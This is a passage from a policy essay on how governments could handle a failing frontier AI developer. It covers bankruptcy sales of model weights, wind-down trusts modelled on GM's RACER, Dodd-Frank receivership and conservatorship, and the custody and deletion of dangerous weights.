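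It is doubtful that *Midlantic* would stop the trustee. In that case, New York and New Jersey could point to specific environmental laws and to a known poison in leaking tanks. A state trying to protect model weights would need a law that sets out how a company must guard them, and would have to show that the danger was identifiable and imminent. Tests showing that the model gave real help with weapons might persuade a judge of the danger, but the state would still need the law. California's act might provide one for a large developer's unreleased models, but it covers models already on sale much less fully.

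The four dissenting justices thought that warning the authorities would usually be enough, because a city or state could step in. They left open an exception for a real emergency that only the trustee could prevent, such as dynamite on a furnace in a school basement. That exception may suit a model well. New York could send workers to remove the oil, but a state agency could protect the weights only if the trustee handed them over and the agency had a secure place to keep them.

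The trustee could also delete the model, which was not possible with the oil. Deleting weights that nobody would buy would cost the creditors nothing, and would end the danger if the trustee could find every copy. Copies might remain on rented machines, with licensees or with former employees, and some might still be running. *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law* (2024) discusses such "orphaned" systems, which keep running after the company that owned them is gone. If one caused harm, the victims might have no owner to sue.

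*Midlantic* also barely addresses sales. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court noted that anyone who takes over a polluted site, including a buyer, must obey the state's environmental laws. A buyer of model weights would likewise have to obey whatever laws apply to it as the new owner. But California's act applies to companies that have trained frontier models, so a buyer that only ran one might not be covered.

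### Foreign buyers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of US businesses, including purchases out of bankruptcy, and can ask the president to block them. When the battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt in 2012, the US arm of the Chinese company Wanxiang won the auction, and the committee cleared the sale in January 2013. The sale excluded A123's military contracts, which went to a US buyer. A full review can take 90 days, with 15 more for the president's decision, so a bankrupt developer short of cash might prefer a lower American bid that could close sooner.

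The committee might not have the power to review a sale of weights alone. It reviews purchases of businesses, and a foreign buyer who took only a file, with no staff, customers or offices, could argue that it had not bought a business. Export controls would then be the main safeguard. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models to most countries, but in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. That left weights under more general controls, such as bans on dealing with sanctioned buyers or helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction. An American buyer could also win the auction and move the weights abroad afterwards.

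### Customers' data

Congress wrote a public safeguard into section 363, but it protects personal information. A company that promised customers not to pass on their data generally cannot break that promise by selling the data in bankruptcy unless the court brings in a privacy ombudsman, holds a hearing and finds no sign that the sale would break other laws.

The genetic-testing company 23andMe tested these rules in 2025, when it tried to sell the data of millions of customers. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission intervened. The court appointed an ombudsman and later approved a sale to a nonprofit connected with the founder, Anne Wojcicki. Baker Donelson concludes from the ruling that state privacy laws still apply to a bankruptcy sale, and that the relevant promise is the formal privacy policy in force on the day of the filing, regardless of any earlier statements on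 the company's website.

An AI developer's records of users' conversations could raise the same problems, especially if a buyer wanted to train a model on them. But the ombudsman's job concerns privacy, and no similar official would examine whether a buyer could keep a dangerous model secure. Congress has gone further for railways, where a judge may let a bankrupt company abandon a line only if that is consistent with the public interest.

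### How nuclear material differs

A company needs a licence to hold the uranium or plutonium used in reactors, and bankruptcy does not cancel the licence. Its safety conditions continue to apply, and the company must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about the filing at once. Nobody can take over the licence without the commission's written consent. When FirstEnergy Solutions, which owned nuclear plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania, went bankrupt in 2018, the commission had to approve the transfer of the licences before the reorganised company could take them over.

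This settles much of the safety question before an auction begins, because a bidder without a suitable licence cannot receive the material. A trustee who tried to abandon nuclear material would also face the kind of specific safety law that *Midlantic* requires to block abandonment. No such licence exists for holding model weights, so a bankruptcy judge would have no list of approved buyers.

### Three bidders for one model

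Suppose a bankrupt developer owes $15 billion to lenders with a claim on its weights and $45 billion to other creditors. Its main model is unusually good at finding ways into computer systems. Three American buyers make offers.

| Bidder | Offer | Plan for the model | Paid to ordinary creditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fund | $30 billion | Sell access to anyone and cut the security team | 33 cents on the dollar |
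| Rival developer | $24 billion | Keep the filters and most of the security team | 20 cents |
| Research consortium | $20 billion | Keep it at one guarded site for vetted users | 11 cents |

The managers would normally recommend the fund, because their duty is to get as much as they can for the estate. The Congressional Research Service's *Bankruptcy Basics* (2022) describes maximising the total return to creditors as one of the two central aims of US bankruptcy law. Choosing the consortium instead would cost the ordinary creditors $10 billion.

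Some of those creditors might be victims of an earlier accident, who would probably recover only part of their losses, as Trout (2025) noted in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. If victims held $9 billion of the ordinary claims in this example, they would receive $3 billion from the fund's offer but $1 billion from the consortium's. Choosing the safest buyer would protect people from future harm but leave creditors, including the victims, with less money.

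Judges do not always have to accept the highest offer, and can consider whether a buyer has the money, whether the sale process was fair and whether the deal is likely to close. They also differ on how far to favour a higher price over keeping the auction result final. Debtwire, a corporate debt news service, compares two cases in which a higher offer arrived after the auction ended. The judge in the Rite Aid bankruptcy refused the late offer and kept to the original sale of the company's ice cream business, while the judge in the 23andMe case accepted one from Wojcicki's nonprofit.

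Legal obstacles can help a safer bidder by making a sale to a riskier one less certain. Suppose the fund's money came from abroad, and the foreign-investment committee might block its purchase. If the committee blocked it, the model would have aged by the time of a second auction and might fetch only $8 billion. With a 60% chance of approval, the fund's $30 billion offer would be worth about $21.2 billion on average, less than the rival's $24 billion. The judge could then approve the rival for purely financial reasons. The fund's offer would be worth more than the rival's only if its chance of approval was above about 73%.

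If the fund were American and broke no law, the judge would have much less legal basis to intervene. The government could appear at the hearing and describe the danger, but the judge could not rule simply on a personal view of what was safe. In 1984 the Supreme Court wrote that the Bankruptcy Code does not authorise "freewheeling consideration of every conceivable equity", and the *Midlantic* dissenters repeated the phrase. If a state law required any holder of such a model to protect it, the judge could ask the fund to show that it would comply.

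The government could also bid for the model or offer to add $6 billion to the rival's bid. It would need money and legal authority for either, and the fund could respond by raising its offer.

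## Could the useful and the dangerous parts be separated and wound down?

A bankruptcy auction would hand a developer's dangerous model to the winning bidder. In 2008 and 2009, governments sometimes separated the bad parts of a company instead so that the healthy business could carry on, an approach known as a ring-fenced wind-down. The closest precedents for an AI developer are Citigroup, the US carmakers and the land that General Motors (GM) polluted.

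### Citigroup's guaranteed assets

In November 2008 lenders and foreign depositors were leaving Citigroup, and regulators expected its main bank to run out of cash within days. Early on Saturday 22 November the company asked the government to guarantee in full a $306 billion pool of mortgages and other assets that investors feared. Officials considered moving the assets into a separate company, as the New York Fed had done for Bear Stearns, but nobody could price them quickly enough. Officials also rejected a conservatorship because it would have looked like nationalisation.

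Officials left the assets on Citigroup's books and offered a less generous guarantee, according to *Extraordinary Financial Assistance Provided to Citigroup, Inc* (2011), an audit by SIGTARP, the inspector general for TARP. Under the final terms, Citigroup would bear the first $39.5 billion of losses, which was more than officials expected the pool to lose, and 10% of any further losses. The government would bear the other 90%, and it received about $7 billion of preferred shares as payment. If the pool had lost $50 billion, Citigroup would have borne about $40.5 billion and the government about $9.5 billion.

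The guarantee mainly restored confidence. On the next trading day the yearly cost of insuring Citigroup's debt fell from 4.6% to 3.6% of the amount insured. A New York Fed official told the auditors that the deal had convinced "the skittish market" that the government was taking the risk, although Citigroup kept most of it. The government lost nothing on the guarantee.

Officials and Citigroup took almost a year after the rescue to agree on which assets the guarantee covered, and they finished 36 days before it ended. Officials excluded foreign assets, shares and anything issued since mid-March 2008, and Citigroup had to replace about $100 billion of the pool. They could take that long because the assets stayed with Citigroup.

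A similar guarantee might persuade cloud companies to keep renting computers to a failing developer by limiting their losses on unpaid rent, but it would not protect the model weights.

### Dividing the carmakers

GM filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009 and asked the court the same day to approve the sale of nearly all its assets to a new company that the Treasury was financing. The judge agreed in July, and the new GM was in business 40 days after the filing. It took on only some of the debts. The old company, renamed Motors Liquidation Company, kept the other debts and the unsold assets. Chrysler had gone through the same kind of sale between April and June.

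The court case was quick because the government had spent months preparing it and was the main lender. It had lent GM $19.4 billion before the filing, rejected the company's first recovery plan in March and given it until June to write a better one. Most of the union, dealers and other parties had agreed to terms by then. A group of creditors refused, and GM filed for bankruptcy. The Treasury then lent another $30 billion to carry the company through the split.

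The Treasury put a total of $50.2 billion into GM, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (2014), though the Treasury has also used a figure of $49.5 billion. Most of the loans became a 60.8% stake in the new company. The Treasury needed $43.52 a share to break even, but it sold its shares for $27.50 to $38.32 between 2010 and 2013. It lost $11.2 billion, or $10.5 billion after counting other income from the investment.

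The full cost was higher because the tax authorities let the new GM set $45 billion of the old company's losses and other costs against future profits, which a company leaving bankruptcy normally cannot do. The Treasury also lost about $1.3 billion of the $12.5 billion it put into Chrysler, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Treasury sells rest of GM stock, ends bailout with $10.5-billion loss* (2013).

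### A trust for the polluted land

The old GM still owned 89 properties in 14 states, and 59 of them were known to be contaminated. Federal and state agencies had filed claims against it for the cleanup costs. The agencies settled in October 2010, and in 2011 the properties went to the new Revitalizing Auto Communities Environmental Response Trust, or RACER.

According to the Justice Department's *United States Announces Approximately $773 Million Settlement with GM*, the old GM paid $641 million in cash, handed over other assets worth about $120 million and had already spent $11.5 million on the contaminated sites. Of the cash, $431 million went into separate accounts for the sites, $68 million into a shared reserve, and at least $142 million towards running the trust and preparing the land for reuse. The cash was public money, from a loan that the Treasury and Canada's export credit agency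 had made to wind down the old company.

The reserve mattered because nobody knew the full cost of the cleanup. *Building an Environmental Response Trust* (2024), a review by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reports that at many sites the agencies had not finished working out what needed cleaning when they signed. Elliott Laws, who had run the EPA's waste office in the 1990s, took charge of the trust, according to ENR's *$773 Million Settlement With Old GM Will Spur Cleanup at Former Sites*. His duty was limited to cleaning up the land, under budgets that the EPA and the other lead agencies approved, and then putting it back into use.

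The clean-up has made slow progress. TNCP News' *RACER Trust a Catalyst for More Than 72,000 Jobs* reports that regulators have signed off on 58 formerly contaminated parcels, a figure that appears to come from the trust itself. At Moraine, Ohio, where a car-glass maker now occupies the old assembly plant, the clean-up was still going on in 2024.

### The same split for an AI developer

Officials could divide an AI developer along similar lines. They would first need to list every model and find every copy. Engineers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model during training, so that they can resume after a fault. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and existing security standards cover these copies poorly, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI,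 the speaker said some weights are still stored on researchers' own laptops. GM negotiated in public for months, but an AI developer's employees could take copies of its models during that time, so officials would have to finish the list and restrict access before they announced the split.

The next step would be to set up a service company to run the existing models for hospitals, government agencies and businesses. It would take over the customer contracts, the safety filters, the staff who run them and enough rented computers to meet demand. It would not train new frontier models, and customers' payments could probably cover its costs for a while. Any buyer would have to agree to keep the filters on.

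A trust would own a separate closed unit, which would hold the most dangerous weights, the unreleased models and the training code. Its custodian could guard, test or destroy them but not sell, publish or improve them. Anything doubtful should go to the closed unit first, because the custodian could release a harmless model later but might not recover every copy of a dangerous one sold by mistake.

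The closed unit would need its own money. These invented figures suggest a yearly budget:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 50 guards | $6 million |
| 80 security engineers | $60 million |
| 40 staff who know the models | $60 million |
| Computers for testing and monitoring | $40 million |
| Audits, premises and administration | $14 million |
| Total | $180 million |

Ten years would cost $1.8 billion. A reserve in the same proportion as RACER's would bring the total to about $2.1 billion, less than two weeks of Anthropic's computing bills. A purpose-built secure site would cost extra. *Proof of Retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that storing one model for thirty years would cost about $10,000.

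The trust would also need a rule for each item, written before the handover:

| Item | Where it goes | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Models on general sale | Service company | Keep while customers use them, then send to the closed unit |
| Models limited to vetted users | Closed unit | Keep one copy and review the decision every year |
| Unreleased models | Closed unit | Destroy after six months unless the custodian records a reason to keep them |
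| Checkpoints and spare copies | Closed unit | Destroy as soon as the list is complete |
| Training code | Closed unit | Keep sealed, and release only what the service company needs for repairs |
| Safety tests and access logs | Closed unit and regulator | Keep as evidence |

The custodian would propose each destruction and a public agency would approve it, much as the lead agencies approve RACER's budgets. There are good reasons to keep some dangerous models. Accident victims may need one as evidence, and security researchers may need to study it if a stolen copy is already in use. *Proof of Retention* notes that Anthropic has promised to keep every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. A settlement would have to specify whether that promise passed to the trust.

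### What RACER would solve

RACER's structure would address the risk that a trustee sends the guards home to save money. The custodian's budget would sit in a separate trust, so the custodian would not have to compete with the bankrupt company's creditors for it each month. One named person would be responsible for the weights and, because that duty was narrow, would have no reason to sell a model to raise money.

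Getting the money would be harder than it was with GM. Environmental laws had given the agencies claims against the old company, so it had a reason to settle with them. No similar law requires an AI developer to pay for guarding a model after the company closes. The Treasury's power to make new TARP commitments also ended in October 2010, so Congress would have to provide another source of funds.

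RACER also took over land, which nobody could copy, whereas even a well-funded custodian of model weights could not be sure of holding the only copy.

### Keeping the weights in one place

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed public cases of stolen model weights by December 2025, but AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A closed unit full of dangerous models would be an obvious target for them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protection the unit would need, known as Security Level 5, which could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's best state hackers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a purpose-built site that could meet that standard.

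A custodian appointed in a crisis could not build such a site in a few weeks. The weights would probably have to go to an existing classified facility or stay in the developer's data centre with new guards. If the weights leaked, the trust could not shut down systems that others built with them, as the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) warns.

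### When both halves need the same model

New GM could make cars without the contaminated land, but an AI service company might need the dangerous model to operate. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted users, and said that both were the same underlying model. Mythos has some of the safeguards lifted. With Fable, separate filters catch requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If officials locked up the weights of Mythos, they would lock up Fable too.

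The service company could fall back on older models. Anthropic's customers briefly had to do this when it suspended both new models soon after the launch, before later restoring them. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary, attributes the suspension to the Trump administration's security fears. A permanent withdrawal would hurt the service company more, since customers who wanted the best model would move to a rival.

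Alternatively, the closed unit could run the dangerous model itself and sell filtered access to the service company. That would keep the weights in one place, but the custodian's duty would no longer be narrow. The custodian would need thousands of chips and would be responsible for a service that hospitals relied on, and every extra customer would make the model harder to switch off. Officials could keep the two parts truly separate only by moving customers to older models.

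### Staff who leave

If a clean-up engineer left RACER, the trust could hire another, because the pollution was still there to measure. Knowledge of a frontier model is harder to replace. Its engineers know which tests it failed and how its filters work, and they also know how to build another model.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that few researchers can meaningfully advance the most capable models. The custodian could therefore identify most of the important people and offer them pay to stay, which is why the budget above allows $1.5 million a year for each model specialist. But even a few departures would matter, and Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that are difficult to monitor. Most noncompete agreements are unenforceable in California. Trade-secret law bars departing staff from taking files but not from using their general skills.

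### Proving that a model is gone

Nobody can yet prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Training spreads many copies across different chips, and even with tamper-proof logs, someone might extract the weights by measuring the hardware's physical signals. This would be easier for the developer's own staff than for outsiders. *ZK-APEX* (2025) offers a way to prove that a user's copy of a model has been altered to forget particular data, but it does not cover erasing the original, because an archived copy may remain on the device.

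Keeping a model is easier to prove. A custodian could register a digital fingerprint of the file and regularly publish a short mathematical proof that it still has the file, without revealing the contents. *Proof of Retention* points out that a dishonest developer could register a file of zeros, so an auditor would have to check the original. The proof also would not rule out copies held by others.

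The custodian could still reduce the risk by wiping drives in front of inspectors, collecting laptops and requiring cloud companies to certify that they had deleted their copies. A government would have to plan for a missing copy to turn up anyway. The trust should therefore keep a record of each destroyed model's answers to a fixed set of questions, so that investigators could recognise the model if someone ran it again.

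## Does the Dodd-Frank Act reach an AI developer?

To split up a failing developer, a government would need the legal power to take it over, people able to run it and money to pay for the work. Congress provided all three for large financial companies in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, so that officials would not have to improvise as they had with Bear Stearns and AIG. Title I lets the Fed supervise a company closely while it is still healthy, and Title II lets the FDIC take over a company that is failing. Both apply to companies that do almost all of their business in finance, and a company that sells access to AI models does not. However, a developer with a great deal of cash might come close to meeting one part of the test for a financial company.

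### Title I: supervision before trouble

The act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, in which the Treasury secretary and the heads of the main financial regulators watch for threats to the whole financial system. The council can put a company that is not a bank under Fed supervision, a step known as systemic designation. At least two-thirds of the voting members must agree, including the Treasury secretary, which means seven votes when all ten voting seats are filled.

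The council's guidance in the Federal Register (2023) sets out two grounds for designating a company. Either its financial distress could threaten US financial stability, or its activities could do so because of their size, concentration or links to other firms. The second ground can apply even to a company with plenty of money. It looks useful against a rich but careless AI developer, provided the developer's activities threaten the financial system. A developer whose model helped someone build a weapon would not qualify unless the damage also threatened banks and markets.

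Designated companies must meet Fed rules on capital, cash reserves and risk management. They must also write a living will, a plan for closing the company in an ordinary bankruptcy without wider damage. If the Fed and the FDIC agree that a plan is not credible, they can restrict the company's growth and eventually make it sell businesses. Large banks must write these plans too. In April 2016 the two agencies rejected five banks' plans, including JPMorgan's. That December they found that Wells Fargo's revised plan still fell short, and barred the bank from setting up new international banking units or buying nonbank businesses until it fixed the faults.

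The council has designated four companies that were not banks: AIG, the insurers Prudential and MetLife, and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled its designation. The council had worked out what would happen if MetLife got into distress but had not assessed how likely that was, although its own guidance called for this. It had also refused to consider what supervision would cost MetLife. The judge found both decisions arbitrary. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018, and by the end of that year the council had released the other three companies.

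The council's approach has since changed with each administration. In 2019 it decided to address risky activities across an industry first, and to designate a single company only if that did not work. It also promised to weigh costs against benefits and to assess the likelihood of distress, as the MetLife ruling required. The 2023 guidance dropped those commitments. On 25 March 2026 the council proposed to restore most of the 2019 approach, according to a law firm's summary, Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026). Comments closed on 14 May. A July audit by the inspectors general of the financial agencies, CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), still described the changes as proposals, so the 2023 guidance remained in force.

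The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the proposal would, for the first time, have the council consider obstacles to economic growth and "economic security" when it looks for risks. Officials might try to apply that wording to the loss of a major AI service. But guidance only describes how the council will use its power and cannot extend that power to companies outside finance.

### Title II: taking over a failing company

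Before a takeover under Title II, the boards of the Fed and the FDIC must normally each recommend it by a two-thirds vote. The Treasury secretary then consults the president and makes several findings, mainly that the company is in default or close to it, that an ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm US financial stability, and that no private rescue is available.

If the company's directors object, the Treasury secretary must ask a federal judge in Washington, under seal, to authorize the takeover. The judge has 24 hours and may review only the findings that the company is in or near default and that it is a financial company. If the judge has not ruled by then, the takeover goes ahead automatically. An AI developer could therefore argue on the first day that it is not a financial company.

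The FDIC then becomes the receiver. The act requires it to close the company, so Title II cannot serve as a conservatorship. But the FDIC can set up a temporary bridge company to take over the parts worth keeping, and can run it for two years with up to three one-year extensions. The FDIC can transfer contracts to the bridge company without the other side's consent, and suppliers generally cannot cancel just because the receivership has begun. A similar power over an AI developer might stop licensors from blocking a transfer, which they often could do in an ordinary bankruptcy.

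The money comes from the Orderly Liquidation Fund, a line of credit from the Treasury to the FDIC. Suppose a financial company reported $200 billion of assets and owed $180 billion. The FDIC could borrow up to 10% of the reported assets, or $20 billion, in the first 30 days. If it then valued the assets at $150 billion, it could borrow up to 90% of that, or $135 billion, to keep the good businesses running while it sold them. Shareholders would lose everything before creditors lost anything. Creditors would recover at most $150 billion, so they would lose at least $30 billion, or about 17 cents on the dollar. If the sales did not repay the Treasury, the FDIC would have to collect the difference first from creditors who had received extra payments and then from other large financial companies.

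The government has never used Title II. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the FDIC relied on older banking law because Title II excludes insured banks. If officials used Title II on an AI developer, they would be trying its 24-hour hearing and fund for the first time in the middle of a crisis.

### The 85 percent test

Title II covers a company if at least 85% of its revenue came from financial activities in either of its last two complete financial years. eCFR's *Predominantly engaged in activities that are financial or incidental thereto* lists the activities that count as financial, which include lending, insurance, securities dealing, tax preparation and carrying cheques between banks. Data processing counts only if the data are "financial, banking or economic". Officials can also consider all of a company's circumstances, but they must still find that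 it reaches 85%.

Anthropic falls far short of the 85% threshold. Its prospectus gives its industry code as 7372, which the Securities and Exchange Commission uses for packaged software. The code does not settle the legal question, but it describes the business well. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, most of it from usage charges, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). To reach 85% that year, it would have needed about $26 billion of financial income on top of those sales.

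Interest on Anthropic's cash does not change the result. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) puts that interest at more than $1 billion in the first half of 2026, when sales were $16.3 billion. Even if all of it counted as financial revenue, it would make up only about 6% of the total.

Some of the sales might count too. A bank may pay Anthropic to process its accounts, and a person may use a subscription to prepare a tax return. But in that half-year Anthropic would have needed about $13.7 billion of its $16.3 billion of sales to come from work like this. Its early growth came from coding, which is not on the list.

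If a young developer had raised $3 billion and sold nothing, all of its income would be interest, and officials might argue that it met the revenue test. But it would have few customers and little debt, so its failure would be unlikely to threaten the financial system.

### How cash could bring a developer under Title I

Title I has the same revenue test, but a company can also qualify if 85% of its assets are financial. The rule, eCFR's *Definitions Relating to Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act (Regulation PP)* (2013), leaves cash out of the calculation but treats cash equivalents, such as Treasury bills due within three months, as financial assets. It also treats customers' unpaid bills as financial assets by default, although the company can argue otherwise.

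A hypothetical developer holds $230 billion in bank deposits and Treasury bills, and its customers owe it $10 billion. The table shows what share of its assets would count as financial.

| Where the $230 billion is | With $30 billion of computers and other assets | With $60 billion of computers and other assets |
|---|---|---|
| All in Treasury bills | 89% | 80% |
| Half in Treasury bills, half in bank accounts | 81% | 68% |
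| All in bank accounts | 25% | 14% |

Only the developer with all its money in Treasury bills and few other assets reaches 85%. Anthropic's result would depend on where it keeps its money and how much its computers and leases are worth on its balance sheet at the end of the year. Because a company can meet the test in either of the last two complete years, a balance sheet from the end of 2026 could support a designation until the end of 2028, even if the company had spent much of the money by then.

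Such a designation could also allow the use of Title II. The law, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, defines a "financial company" to include any nonbank company already under Fed supervision. An FDIC (2013) board memo shows that the 85% revenue test applies to companies that qualify through their activities. On that reading, a developer that the council designated because of its assets would not have to pass the revenue test again.

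A court might well reject the argument. The act counts assets "related to activities that are financial in nature", and a developer could say that it holds Treasury bills to pay for computers and staff, as any software company might. It could also move the money into bank accounts before the end of the year. Even if a court accepted the argument, the council would have to show that the developer threatened financial stability, and Anthropic's cash would make sudden distress look unlikely. A government should know about this route but not rely on it.

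### Reaching the businesses around the developer

The council can also designate payment and clearing systems under Title VIII of the act, which has no 85% test. In 2012 it designated eight, including the clearing houses that settle most US share trades and many derivatives. If a developer built a network that banks used to settle purchases made by AI agents, the council could designate it, and regulators could set standards for its cash reserves and reliability. Title VIII would not let them regulate how the developer trained its models or guarded the weights.

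If an AI developer lent money to customers through a subsidiary, the council could designate only that subsidiary, as it did with GE Capital, the lending arm of an industrial group that also made jet engines. General Electric then sold most of its lending business, and the council lifted the designation. An AI developer could likewise close its lending subsidiary.

The Dodd-Frank Act is more likely to reach the companies that own a developer's chips. Under the rules, leasing equipment counts as a financial activity if the owner does not operate the equipment, the lease lasts at least 90 days and the deal meets certain other conditions. A company that buys chips only to lease them to Anthropic could therefore get all of its revenue from financial activities. The company that is buying $63 billion of Broadcom equipment might qualify. Augment Pulse's newsletter article *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed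 from the record* describes a similar deal in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $36 billion of debt to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic.

If such a leasing company failed and the government made the findings that Title II requires, the FDIC could take it over. The FDIC would then own the chips and collect the rent, and it could keep the computers running while the developer's customers moved elsewhere. But as the developer's landlord, it would have no power over the developer's staff or models. If the developer had stopped paying, the FDIC could take the chips back, but that would shut down the service that customers needed.

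CoreWeave would be much harder to reach. It operates its data centres itself and sells computing for every kind of work, so little of its revenue would count as financial. The banks that lend to such companies already have regulators, who could make them hold more capital against loans for AI chips. That would protect the financial system if a developer failed, but not the developer's customers or the security of its models.

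Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, US bank regulators can also inspect services that outside companies perform for banks, which could include an AI model used to check payments. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act goes further, letting financial supervisors name technology suppliers as critical, inspect them and fine them for refusing to cooperate. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They could add an AI developer if enough banks came to depend on it, but they could not take the company over.

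### What an AI version would have to replace

Changing the 85% test would not be enough to make Dodd-Frank work for AI developers. A new law would need its own trigger, receiver, fund and form of living will.

The trigger would have to identify both the companies covered and the events that allow a takeover. California's frontier AI act covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and places extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. A federal law could borrow those limits, which are much easier to check than whether a company is "systemically important". It would also need to make danger to public safety or essential services the condition for a takeover, instead of danger to financial stability. A judge could confirm within 24 hours that a company had missed its computing bills, but would find it much harder to decide in that time whether a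 model was too dangerous to leave with its developer, because experts might disagree about the tests.

The FDIC closed 465 banks between 2008 and 2012, often selling a bank on a Friday and reopening its branches the next business day, but it has no comparable experience with model weights. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models but does not run companies. A workable receiver would probably combine the FDIC's lawyers and accountants with security engineers who already had clearances and had practised taking control of a developer's systems.

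The fund would have two different jobs. The first, keeping the service running, could largely pay for itself because customers pay far more than it costs to serve them. At Anthropic's latest sales, six months of service would cost about $5 billion before staff and overheads and bring in about $34 billion if all customers stayed. The fund could lend the $5 billion and be repaid from those sales, so a buyer of the service would not take on that debt.

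Guarding dangerous models would bring in no money. The closed unit described earlier would need about $2.1 billion over ten years, or $210 million a year. A levy of about 0.2% on the current sales of Anthropic and OpenAI would cover it. Under Dodd-Frank, the many other financial companies pay only after a failure. An AI levy collected after one of two large developers had failed would fall mostly on the other, which might be in trouble at the same time. Collecting the money in advance would be safer.

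Besides the contracts and debts covered in a bank's living will, an AI developer's would need to list every copy of the weights, the staff the service could not run without, and an older model that customers could use if officials withdrew the newest. Regulators could test the plan before any failure, for instance by giving the developer a day to list the copies and then searching for one it had missed. If the plan failed the test, they could stop the developer from training larger models until it wrote a better plan, much as they restricted Wells Fargo.

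### A proposal for bank-style rules on AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) tries to adapt several of these ideas. It proposes supervising developers as a group, because a weakness in one company's systems may also exist in its rivals'. "Macro-prudential" is a banking term for rules aimed at the financial system as a whole. The plan covers models that developers use internally, which are often their most capable and currently among the least regulated.

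Mehta would put the most important developers in a tier called "Systemically Important AI Institutions", with stricter requirements than the rest. A government coordinator would collect reports of dangerous abilities and security breaches and pass them to expert groups. Three measures would then determine how much testing and restriction each model needed.

One measure estimates how much harm a misbehaving model could do. It multiplies the computing used in training by scores between 0 and 1 for the model's autonomy and reach. In Mehta's example, a developer uses an AI agent for its own research. Training took 3 × 10^26 calculations, and the best estimates are 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which gives 3.15 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the coordinator uses the top of each range, 0.85 and 0.25. The result is about 6.4 × 10^25, above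 the invented limit of 5 × 10^25 for the strictest level. Incomplete disclosure therefore puts the developer in the strictest level, and a real law could use the same principle.

Another measure counts hours of safety testing but gives less weight to testers who work for the developer or have limited access. In the example, 1,680 hours count as 588, and the requirement is 1,000. Independent testers with full access could make up the shortfall in 412 hours, while those with the limited access that the example gives a government institute would need 1,030. This would give the developer a reason to grant outsiders better access. The last measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. The model in the example fails this one too, and the coordinator responds by cutting its network access, stopping it from adding users and requiring an independent test.

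Mehta's measure of potential harm scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models so far, so it can miss a rise in danger across the whole industry. If every developer doubled the autonomy of its agents, each would keep the same score although all had become more dangerous. Mehta would also watch for models that cross agreed danger limits and for rapid gains on standard tests of AI agents. These checks might catch the change, but a fixed scale would be better.

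Reach is also a poor measure of the danger of theft. A powerful model kept in a closed unit would have almost no reach and would score near zero, but a thief who copied it could use it for anything. Mehta proposes a minimum reach score for highly capable models, and that minimum would have to be large to reflect the risk.

Mehta's "safety buffers" resemble bank capital less than their name suggests. Bank capital absorbs losses, whereas these buffers are tests, audits and limits on what a model may do, so they could make an accident less likely but could not compensate anyone afterwards. Mehta acknowledges that nobody can audit an AI system's capabilities the way they can audit a balance sheet, and that AI has no equivalent of a central bank to contain a crisis once it starts.

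The proposal is also closer to Title I than to Title II. Its version of a living will is a plan for retiring a dangerous model or shutting it down in an emergency, which would help a receiver find hidden dependencies. But the proposal includes no receiver, bridge company or fund, and does not specify who would guard the weights if the developer ran out of money. The special tier has no numerical thresholds. It would cover developers whose capabilities, computing power or links to other businesses made their failure important to the whole AI industry. Mehta would let developers challenge a designation in court, and the MetLife ruling would give them a good idea of how to attack a loosely defined one.

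The plan is a voluntary pilot for now because the agencies that would run it cannot require developers to report. Mehta hopes Congress will later turn it into law, but warns that a hostile government could misuse the reporting system, for example to pressure developers it disfavours. Even before Congress acts, the pilot could help a future receiver know where the copies are and whom to call, if developers write shutdown plans and officials practise using them.

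## Could a government place an AI developer in conservatorship?

A conservatorship, unlike a Title II receivership, would keep an AI developer running, which may be the better choice if hospitals and businesses depend on its service. The 2008 conservatorship statute covers only housing-finance bodies, so Congress would have to write a new law for AI. Congress could borrow from that statute, from nuclear law, and from an act that Britain's Parliament passed in a single day in 2025 to keep a steelworks open.

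### How officials took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In the U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*, Congress let the housing regulator FHFA appoint itself conservator of a company on any of twelve grounds. Some were financial, such as being unlikely to pay debts on time. Others concerned conduct, including unsafe business practices, wilful breach of a final order and hiding records from examiners. The consent of the company's board was also enough.

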